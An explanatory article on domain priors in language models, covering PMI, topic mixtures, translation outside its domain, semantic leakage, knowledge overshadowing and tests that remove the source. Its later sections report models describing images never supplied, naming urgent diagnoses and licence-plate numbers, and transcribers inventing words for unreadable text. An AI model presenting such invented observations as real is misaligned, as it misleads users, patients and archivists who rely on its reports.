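# Domain priors in language models: when the topic of a text outweighs what the text says

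## What a domain prior is

A language model that summarises, transcribes or classifies a text, image or recording should base its output on that source. It also draws on expectations from training about what sources of that kind usually contain. A domain prior is the part of those expectations that comes from the source's topic, or domain. When the model gives the prior too much weight, its output contains words that suit the topic but that the source does not support.

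Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*. In a BBC article, the chairman of an advisory group at the Scottish Chambers of Commerce said that "many Scottish businesses will have a successful 2017". A model's one-sentence summary was that the Chambers had "issued a warning about the outlook for the economy in 2017". The chairman's sentence contains no warning, but economic news often does. Chae and colleagues suggest that the model used the word because, given an article about the economy, it favours words that are probable in economic news and neglects the article's details.

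The example illustrates the error well but is weak evidence about its cause. The model wrote that sentence while using an earlier method for reducing unsupported content, which takes no account of topic (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022, *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*). The chairman's statement also had a more cautious context than the extract suggests. In the Scottish Chambers of Commerce's *Latest Scottish Economic Survey Results*, it is "good news for the economy", but it appears under a headline announcing that "same as usual" was no longer an option.

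### Probabilities with and without a source

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in BART, a summarisation model that Chae and colleagues used. These probabilities add up to 1. A decoding procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

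These probabilities depend on the input. Conditioning on a source means computing them with the source in the input, which gives p(token | source, text so far) instead of p(token | text so far). *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) illustrates the difference with a table that lists a person's month of birth. A model without the table gives each month a probability of roughly 1/12, while a model with the table puts most of the probability on one month. Suppose that month is March, and the model with the table gives it 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 equally among the other eleven. Three quantities follow from these numbers.

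The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. For March it is log 0.95 = −0.05 with the table and log(1/12) = −2.48 without it. Logarithms turn the product of the token probabilities in a sentence into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the sentence's score.

Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is over all possible tokens: H = −Σ p log p. It is 2.48 without the table and 0.32 with it, and would be zero if one month had all the probability. Van der Poel and colleagues use entropy to measure a model's uncertainty. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the source supports the prediction, since a model can give most of the probability to a wrong token.

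Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log-probability of a token given the source minus its log-probability without the source. For March it is −0.05 − (−2.48) = 2.43, so the table made March about eleven times as probable. For April it is −2.91, which means the table made April less probable.

A domain prior sits between the two conditions, because the model has the topic but not the source. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, worked out this intermediate condition for multiple-choice questions. In one example, "The bar closed because" can end with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They wanted to know how probable each ending was before the model had read anything about a bar. Giving the model no text worked badly. The estimates varied wildly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been trained to score fragments without context. They therefore kept the word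 "because", which is enough to mark the ending as a cause. Chae and colleagues do something similar for summaries by giving the model a few keywords from the article, which in the Scottish case are "Economy, Businesses, GDP".

The domain prior of a word is thus p(word | topic, text so far). PMI has a matching version that subtracts the log of the domain prior instead of the log of the general probability, and this choice can change the conclusion. In an invented example, the word "effusion" (fluid around the lungs) has a probability of 0.000001 in general text and 0.01 in chest X-ray reports, and a model gives it a probability of 0.02 when shown a particular X-ray. Its PMI relative to the domain prior is log(0.02/0.01) = 0.7, because the image only doubled the probability. Its PMI relative to general text is log(0.02/0.000001) = 9.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the model used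 the image, but nearly all of that value comes from the topic.

A model rarely needs a label to identify the topic. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models each topic as its own distribution over words, and a learner infers the topic from the words it has seen so far. The amount of text the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics, so distinguishing ten thousand topics takes about twice as much text as distinguishing a hundred.

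### Four things that are easy to confuse

A word's overall frequency affects its probability whatever the topic. Holtzman and colleagues describe asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 chooses correctly. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the same country's name.

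A word's frequency within a topic can differ from its frequency in general text. For example, "effusion" is almost absent from general text but routine in chest X-ray reports. These frequencies are properties of the texts, whereas the domain prior is the model's estimate of what to expect given the topic. That estimate can be poor if the training data had few texts of that kind.

The language prior is the broader expectation that text on any topic will have ordinary spelling, words and sentences. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns images of pages into text, on pages with deliberate misspellings. Where the page had "ayreadl", the model wrote "already", a change that would require no knowledge of the page's subject.

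A memorised fact is a particular thing a model learned in training. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that one model wrote "2016 London mayoral election" in its summary of an article that never mentions the year, and the year was correct. A general expectation about election reports might lead a model to include a year, but it would not by itself supply the right one. The model could also have produced 2016 because that year was frequent in its training news, and a single output seldom shows which cause was responsible.

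Correcting for the wrong one of the four can leave the error in place. For example, the remedy that van der Poel and colleagues proposed subtracts a general probability that doesn't depend on the topic, and it did not remove "warning".

### Faithfulness and truth

Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as any part of the output that the source does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source do not count. By this definition, "2016" is a hallucination even though it is true. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the output.

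*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness in answers to questions. An answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. It is factually incorrect only if a claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. A correct answer that adds a true detail from elsewhere is therefore unfaithful but factually correct. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they improve a summary, though this would have excused little in their own study, where over 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were wrong. The stricter test, faithfulness, is the useful one for diagnosing a prior, because even a true addition came from outside the source.

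Faithful output is limited evidence that a model relied on its source, because a word can match the source without having depended on it. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the audio of single words with silence and compared each word's log-probability with and without its audio. Across six systems, 33–49% of the correctly transcribed words kept at least half their probability. When the systems transcribed the silenced recordings, the words and short phrases that had depended least on their own audio still appeared 76–83% of the time, while those that had depended most appeared about 1% of the time. Neighbouring sounds may have helped, so the systems may not have predicted these words from language alone. A low error rate does not rule the problem out, since the share of words that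 kept at least half their probability had almost no rank correlation (0.03) with the rate of wrong words across systems and test sets.

### When relying on a prior is correct

Without priors, transcription of anything imperfect would be much worse. Blank and Davis (2016), in *Prediction Errors but Not Sharpened Signals Simulate Multivoxel fMRI Patterns*, played distorted words to 21 listeners. On some trials, the listeners first saw the correct word in writing. They then reported heavily distorted words correctly 79% of the time, about as often as they reported much clearer words without the written word (84%). Seeing the correct word first improved accuracy on the clearer words by only about six percentage points. A wrong written word did little harm, and reports followed much the same pattern as after a row of Xs. The listeners used the expectation where the sound was poor and dropped it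 where the sound contradicted it.

*Rapid computations of spectrotemporal prediction error support perception of degraded speech* explains that Bayes' theorem is the optimal way to combine prior knowledge with an uncertain signal. The theorem multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a smudged word in a company's accounts is either "loss" or "boss", and "loss" is fifty times as common in accounts. If the smudge hides the first letter completely, the odds stay at 50 to 1 in favour of "loss". If the visible ink is a thousand times as likely to come from a "b" as from an "l", the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of "boss".

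Relying on a prior is correct to the extent that the source is ambiguous. It becomes a fault when the prior counts for more than the clarity of the source justifies. A model that transcribes a word as "loss" despite a legible "b" has this fault, whether it gave too much weight to the prior or too little to the ink.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found that priors apparently both helped and harmed the transcription of one archive, 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Vision-language models made fewer errors than traditional text recognition systems. The best of them got a median of 1.7% of characters wrong, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional system. But some of them corrected the typist's misspelling "avejas" (for *abejas*, bees), and in passages that were mostly quite legible they replaced people's names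 and countries with different ones. Such substitutions barely change the error rate, but in a human-rights archive a changed name may be the most serious error on the page.

A model may discard detail from a page before it writes out the text, so legibility to a person is an imperfect measure of how clear the page is to the model. DeepSeek-OCR can compress a page to different degrees. When Liang and colleagues replaced words with absurd but similar-looking ones, its precision fell by 11 percentage points at the strongest compression they tested and by less than 1 point at the weakest. Relying more on the prior is reasonable when the input is blurred, but here the system's own compression caused the blur.

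A prior can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the rules of the task fully determine the right one. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Llama 3 to decode a word by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It worked out every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had earlier reported the effect in GPT-4, which decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was probable text and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

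At the other extreme, the source contains nothing to read. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior then equals the prior, but a transcript should not present the most likely guess as text on the page. Gardella and colleagues instructed their models to mark unreadable text. On a region with no recoverable writing, most of the models they show still produced plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' priors. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports the same behaviour in audio models, many of which wrote fluent transcripts of recordings without intelligible speech.

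Models can also give their priors too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a model's initial preference between two answers survives once the prompt contains evidence. Simple Bayesian addition of log-odds would give that preference a weight of 1. In nine models the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine discounted their priors. Weighing evidence in a prompt is different from transcribing a page, but the result is a reason to measure how a system weights its prior before correcting it.

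### The order of work

The first step is to remove the source and see which parts of the output remain. Those parts are not necessarily errors, because the prior may have been right. The second step is therefore to change the source so that it contradicts the expectation, and check whether the output changes too. If it doesn't, the third step is to estimate the prior numerically, usually with a reference prompt, which is a prompt with the source removed or replaced. The fourth step is to correct for the prior, either by subtracting the estimate from the model's scores or by changing the training, the instructions or the system around the model. The last step is to test the corrected system on ordinary sources as well as altered ones, because a correction strong enough to keep "avejas" may also make the model misread smudged words that it used to read correctly.

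## How a topic comes to outweigh the source

A topic outweighs a source in two steps. First, the model infers the topic, which makes that topic's typical words more probable. This step is good prediction. The model then makes the error of giving the source too little weight to override those probabilities.

### From a few words to a topic

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, which treats each topic as its own distribution over words, derives the best possible version of the first step for a simplified world. Let D be the number of topics and p_z(a) the probability of word a under topic z. A document has one topic, and each of its words is an independent draw from that topic's distribution. A learner that knows all the topics, but not which of them produced the document, should predict the next word with a mixture:

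p(next word is a | text so far) = Σ_z γ(z) p_z(a)

Here γ(z) is the probability that the document belongs to topic z, given the words so far. If all topics start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

γ(z) = Π_a p_z(a)^C(a) / Σ_y Π_a p_y(a)^C(a)

where C(a) is the number of times word a has appeared. Each word in the text multiplies the numerator by its probability under topic z. The denominator adds up the same product for every topic y, so that the weights sum to 1.

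Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only topics are economic news and football reports, and that they are equally probable at first. The words "inflation", "businesses" and "rates" are each ten times as probable in economic news as in football reports. One of these words favours economic news by 10 to 1, and all three together favour it by 1,000 to 1, so γ for economic news is 0.999. If "warning" has a probability of 0.002 in economic news and 0.0005 in football reports, the three words raise its predicted probability from 0.00125 to 0.002, although the text has not mentioned a warning.

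The weight of a wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the text grows. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two topics, the average amount by which a word's log-probability under the true topic exceeds its log-probability under the wrong one. For two randomly drawn topics it averages just under 1, so each word cuts the odds of a wrong topic by a factor of about 2.7. If the wrong topics are all about equally far from the true one, the number of words needed to identify the topic, which grows logarithmically as mentioned earlier, is about log D, or six words for 512 topics and nine for 8,192. Real topics share most of their common words, so I expect a real text to need more, though a single word like "inflation" can provide much of the evidence.

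A learner that relies on known topics does badly on new ones. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on 32 topics predicted their words about as well as the formula allows, but on a new topic it did worse than a uniform guess over the 64-word vocabulary. When trained on 8,192 topics, the transformer didn't have enough data to learn each one, and instead estimated each word's probability from how often the word had already appeared in the document. This worked equally well on familiar and unfamiliar topics.

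This explains why domain priors exist but not why they outweigh a clear source. In the simplified world, a document has no content beyond its topic, so predicting typical words is always right. A real news article also makes particular statements, and a summary depends on them.

Some evidence suggests that real models represent the topic before they write anything. Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, recorded the hidden states (the numbers that each layer computes) of four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters while the models read questions. The spread of these numbers changed from layer to layer in different ways for mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. Fine-tuning two of the models for particular tasks left these differences largely unchanged. The differences may partly reflect the format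 of the questions, since each of the specialised datasets covered a single domain. The experiment also doesn't establish that the models use this information when they choose words. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) is more directly about word choice, as it treats a language model's next-token probabilities as an implicit estimate of which words suit a document's theme and trains a separate topic model on them. However, it only interprets the probabilities and doesn't test how the language model arrived at them.

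### Weighing the topic against the source

The odds work the same way for speech as for the smudged "loss" or "boss". Suppose a system is transcribing a business bulletin, where "fell" is 20 times as common as "held". If a noisy recording favours "held" by 5 to 1, "fell" is still 4 times as likely, and the system should write it. If a clear recording favours "held" by 1,000 to 1, "held" is 50 times as likely. The system makes a mistake if it gives the clear recording as little weight as the noisy one.

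Logarithms make it possible to say how large the fault must be before it changes the word. Let a be the weight on the prior and b the weight on the evidence:

log-odds of "fell" = a × log 20 − b × log 1,000

In Bayes' theorem, both weights are 1. The system writes "fell" despite the clear recording if a is 1 and b is below 0.43, or if b is 1 and a is above 2.3. The transcript is the same in both cases, so an investigator can't tell from the error alone whether the system overrates the prior or underrates the source.

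GPT-4's trouble with ciphers that had improbable answers is an extreme case, because the coded message determines every letter of the answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same effect in OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On simple ciphers, o1 was 92% accurate when the answer was highly probable text and 47% accurate when it was least probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable answers, but the extra reasoning did not make up the difference. These errors come from the language prior, because the answers varied in how ordinary they were as text, regardless of topic.

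### Translation systems outside their domain

Older machine translation gives the plainest examples of a topic replacing a source. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained separate German–English systems on legal texts, medical texts, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They gave each system the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). The Koran system produced "Take heed of your own souls", the software system produced "Switches to paused", and the medical system produced what looks like the title of a document from the European medicines regulator. Only the subtitle system translated the sentence correctly.

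The German sentence was the same each time and only the training domain changed, so this is good evidence of a topic effect, but the effect comes from training on a single topic. In the mixture formula, a system trained on only one topic gives it a weight of 1 whatever the source contains. Another system, trained on all five corpora together, translated the sentence correctly. Modern language models train on a very wide range of text, so their errors are more likely to come from giving one topic too much weight than from a lack of training on others.

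These systems may also have gotten little information from the source. Koehn and Knowles trained older statistical systems, which assemble translations from stored phrases, on the same texts. The medical one produced "Schaue by dich around", leaving two words in German. If the neural systems got no more from the sentence, then by Bayes' theorem they would have relied on the prior. Their output was usually fluent, though the legal system's "Sughum gravecorn" was an exception. The fluency made it harmful because a reader without German would have had no sign that it was wrong.

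In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Müller, Rios and Sennrich measured how often this happened with a transformer trained on medical texts. It translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". One author rated 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had produced them. In the four unfamiliar domains, an average of 35% of the transformer's translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% for a statistical system. The transformer's figure for medical texts was 2%, the same as for the human reference translations.

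Unknown words explain only part of this. In the software texts, the Koran and the subtitles alike, 18% to 20% of the words had not appeared in training. Yet the neural system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was 17.1 on the software texts, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on the subtitles. Müller and colleagues suggest that a neural translator is in effect a language model of English that takes a representation of the German sentence as input. Its design doesn't force it to cover every word of the source, and when that representation is unlike anything from training, the system can seemingly ignore it. A later attempt to fix this used minimum risk training, which scores whole translations during training instead of single words.

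The 35% measures how often fluent output was disconnected from the source. It does not measure how often medical content replaced the source's content, because the raters' categories did not cover what the wrong translations were about. The sentence about renal impairment shows only that such replacement happened.

### Common associations and rare conditions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that the same thing can happen when a model knows every word in its input, because a common association suppresses a rarer condition in the same prompt. They asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. They attribute the error to "machine learning" overshadowing "African".

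They tested this by training models from scratch on artificial statements. Some statements led to a common answer and others to a rare one, and the two kinds shared most of their words. The paper illustrates this with "Happy New", which leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog", which leads to "Day". The model makes an error when it gives the common answer, "Year", after the rare condition, "Groundhog". The relative hallucination rate, R, is how often the model makes this error divided by how often it gives the common answer when that answer is correct.

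Three quantities raised R. The first was relative popularity, P, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, which ranged from 2 to 100. Relative length, L, is the length of the shared words plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the one word "singer" has to hold its own in a prompt of seven, so L is 7. The last was the size of the model. Changing one quantity at a time, Zhang and colleagues fitted a logarithmic law:

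R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

Length and size follow laws of the same form, with their own constants. P_c is the popularity ratio at which the predicted error rate is zero, and each doubling of P adds α log 2 to the rate. The law can't hold for arbitrarily large P, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

If the common answer has popularity P, someone who saw only the shared words, "Happy", would favour "Year" over "Day" by P to 1, so log P is the prior log-odds of the common answer. Those odds should stop mattering once "Groundhog" appears, because the distinguishing words settle the answer in the training statements. Yet the models' errors rose in step with the prior log-odds. The models treated clear evidence as weak, as in the transcription example, but this experiment controlled how strong the prior was.

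With constants from the artificial data, the law also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on natural-language questions about places, times, logic and other topics. Its average relative error was 8.0%, or about four percentage points when the true error rate is 50%. The evidence on widely used models is much more limited. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o put the chance of finding it alive at 0%. When the question listed the box's contents at greater length, still including "a dead cat", it answered 50%. This change is consistent with the effect of L, but it is only one pair of answers.

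Overshadowing resembles a topic effect, and the machine-learning example may be one. But the experiments varied frequency, length and model size, not the topic. They show that a common association can suppress a condition in the model's input, and a domain prior could work the same way.

### Associations that spread from a single word

In a related effect called semantic leakage, a word in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention things associated with that word, even when they are irrelevant to the question. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves".

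They wrote 109 such prompts and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models. Each prompt had a control without the suspect word, in this case "His favorite food is". A separate program measured which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to "koalas". The Leak-Rate is the percentage of cases in which the continuation of the full prompt was closer, with ties counting as half. A model without leakage would score 50%. Scores ranged from 61% to 86% across the 13 models and the programs used to measure similarity. Llama models tuned to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that tuning.

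Chance alone gives a Leak-Rate of 50%, so if the outputs without leakage split evenly, a rate of 75% means that about half of all outputs leaked, not three-quarters. The measure also ignores how much closer the continuation was to the word, so a slight resemblance counts as much as an obvious link like eucalyptus leaves.

A model can get a low leakage score because it ignores the prompt. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the original prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. The smallest model generally leaked least. On the colour prompts, its Leak-Rate by one of the two similarity measures was 61%, against 72%, 77% and 73% for the larger models in order of size. But it tended to write the same continuation whatever the prompt. For example, it put a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or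 orange. The 3-billion-parameter model's high score was inflated because that model often just repeated the colour from the prompt.

Leakage can occur even when the concept and the question concern different people. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether models leak because they are crudely inferring what the person in the prompt is like, since someone who likes koalas might conceivably share the animals' tastes. It used 246 concept prompts in three configurations. One used pronouns, as in the original study, another used the same name twice ("Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"), and the third attached the concept to someone else ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). In the third configuration, all nine models still scored above 50%, and four of them leaked more than when the names matched.

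The concept therefore only needs to be present. The same is true in the topic-mixture formula, where γ depends only on how often each word has appeared, not on who likes what. We would expect this pattern if part of a language model's prediction works like the formula, although a language model does far more than count words and other mechanisms could produce the same result.

The same study found a more consequential version of this effect in predictions of gender. Chen and colleagues told the models that someone had encountered something stereotypically associated with women, for example by walking past a flower shop, and asked for the person's likely gender. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the sentence mentioned no such thing. Across male and female stereotypes, merely encountering something shifted the answers 73% as much as engaging with it, for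 example by shopping at the flower shop.

Recent large models leak too, at least when they have room to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret word and told them to write a story without revealing it. No story contained the word, but for five of the seven models, another model shown two stories could pick the one written with a given secret 64–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other two, including GPT-5.4, the reader did worse than chance, which Holtzman and West take as a sign that these models steered away from the secret. In two families of open models, the effect was absent or weak at 8 billion parameters and below, while the reader's accuracy reached 83–84% for larger models.

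Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Five-paragraph essays revealed little for most models. The word therefore seems to leak only when a model has open choices to make, such as a setting or a plot. A model has fewer such choices when writing a summary than when writing a story, and almost none when producing a transcript, so leakage rates from stories are a poor guide to leakage in summaries or transcripts.

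These leakage studies establish that a few words are enough to move a prediction towards those words' associations, which is the first of the two steps. They don't establish that a topic outweighs a source, because their prompts contain no statement of Michael's favourite food for a prediction to contradict.

### What happens inside the model

Work on model internals mostly uses prompts that contradict a memorised fact, because researchers can easily construct such contradictions. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the country's capital. They converted each layer's output into word probabilities to see at which layer the model began to prefer "London" or "Warsaw". In every model family, the probabilities of the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

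Vision-language models also seem to start using images late. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) compared, layer by layer, questions that need the image with questions that don't. The internal difference between the two groups began to grow sharply around layers 18–20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 20–22 in Gemma-3-4B. The paper's interpretation is that earlier layers process the image but do not yet use it to work out the answer.

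Researchers disagree about whether a particular component sets the balance between the prompt and prior knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier work that found a single direction in one layer's activations that continuously adjusts how much a model relies on each. The researchers found it in models they had fine-tuned to choose between the two, so ordinary models may not have such a direction. Other studies look at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that the heads involved in this competition specialise by field of knowledge, more so in larger models. If that holds generally, a correction that works for one topic could fail for another. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a finding that heads which favour the prompt and heads which favour memory can switch roles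 when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

Changes to the prompt can also easily shift the balance. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to rely more on memory, but rewording the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, a similar insertion lowered that share by tens of percentage points. These experiments tested memorised facts rather than domain priors, but they are a reason not to describe any model as giving its prior a fixed weight.

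The error can also go against the prior, as it did in the nine models above that discounted theirs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs from a prompt. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief read experimental evidence and moved to a probability of 0.51, as if it had held no prior. Combining the same prior and evidence by formula gave 0.74.

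One reason for this instability may be that models don't track how much evidence supports a prediction. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how many new tosses a model's existing belief was worth. They showed nine models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as counts of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far the estimates moved.

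An ideal observer would count the 64 tosses as 64 in either form. The models weighted them as if there were between 20 and 53 tosses when they read a record and between 9 and 151 when they read a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and work out its weight each time from the text they reread. Coin tosses have no topic, so the result bears on domain priors only by analogy, but it suggests that a source's form could affect its influence as much as its clarity does. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they weighted the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 in either form, although their answers then followed the written count even when it was wrong.

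## Testing a model with the source removed

The simplest test for a domain prior is to keep the topic and the request but remove the source. To test the summariser that invented a "warning", we could repeatedly ask it for a one-sentence summary of an article about the Scottish economy, without giving it an article. If many of the summaries mention a warning, the model treats warnings as probable in economic news.

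The second step is to compare the summaries the model writes without an article with those it writes when given one. A match on one article proves little, because that article may really contain a warning. But summaries of different articles should differ, so if the model writes much the same thing about fifty articles as it does without one, that content can't be coming from the articles.

### Descriptions of missing images

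In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran this test on models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent each question without an image and without mentioning that one was missing. They used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of answers that did neither. This rate averaged more than 60% across the categories for the models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

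Some answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and the number of people in a crowd, which it put at 98. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The 60% may be somewhat too high. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) had people label 420 answers to questions with blank or wrong images. An automatic judge that saw only the answer, like the one Asadi and colleagues used, flagged 96% of the answers that people considered mirages, but people considered only 48% of the answers it flagged to be mirages. That judge was a weaker model than GPT-5, and answers about a wrong image are harder to judge than answers about no image, so the error on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

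A mirage rate measures how often a model answers, so studying a domain prior also requires looking at what the answers contain. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image without providing any images: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but more responses named a disease. Many of the diagnoses were urgent, such as melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack.

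These 200 answers are close to a direct sample from a domain prior, p(diagnosis | type of image). However, the prompt probably pushed them towards disease, because it stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". The experiment also covered only one model.

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation for the lean towards disease. Ordinary training data never pair a question with a missing image, so training doesn't determine what a model should do in that case. Suppose the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

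p(answer | question, no image) = Σ_v p(answer | question, v) p(v | question)

where v ranges over possible images. Images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, so the likely images are disproportionately of disease. This fits the results, but the averaging is an assumption that they did not test directly.

### High scores without the source

Asadi and colleagues also measured how well models do on standard benchmarks without the images. They define the mirage-score as

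mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had average scores of 70–80% across six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones at the upper end. Other counts in the same paper are less extreme for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 69% with them, so its mirage-score would be 47%.

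Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned which answers usually go with which questions. The radiologists presumably hadn't practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the result points to a flaw in the benchmark and is weak evidence about their skill.

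Such scores may only mean that the questions can be answered without the images, not that models ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, once with the images and once without. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the benchmarks.

| Questions about | Answered without the image | Correct without the image | Correct with the image |
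|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 39% | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 33% | 9% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 48% | 31% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 75% | 61% | 74% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 86% | 57% | 60% |
| Expert medical cases (MedXpertQA) | 80% | 41% | 43% |

The same models that gained 77 percentage points from seeing a document gained 3 from seeing a microscope image. They evidently can use images. The MicroVQA result could mean that its questions give away the answers or that the models can't interpret the images, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. (GPT-5.5 returned nothing at all for 79% of the questions without images, so its contribution to the accuracy columns rests on few questions.)

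The mathematics of training leads to the same problem. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores the image has an average training loss only I(A; V | Q) above the best possible model, where

I(A; V | Q) = average of [log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question)]

This is the average PMI between the answer and the image once the question is known. If it is near zero, a model that uses the image and one that doesn't will do about equally well in training and on a benchmark made from similar questions.

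A model can also get a high mirage-score because it is bad at using the source. *MedMosaic* (2026) tested three models on questions about medical audio with and without the recordings. Without them, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 42.8% to 30.8% for Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B and from 24.1% to 21.0% for Audio Flamingo 3. These results give mirage-scores of 63%, 72% and 87%. Audio Flamingo 3, the weakest model, has the highest score because its accuracy was only 3.1 points higher with the recordings than without them.

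### Answers that are right by luck

Some correct answers without a source are lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, flipping a coin gives 50% accuracy, so a model that reaches 80% with the images would have a mirage-score of 62.5% even if it had no useful expectations at all. The remedy is to subtract the chance rate c from both accuracies:

corrected score = (accuracy without source − c) / (accuracy with source − c)

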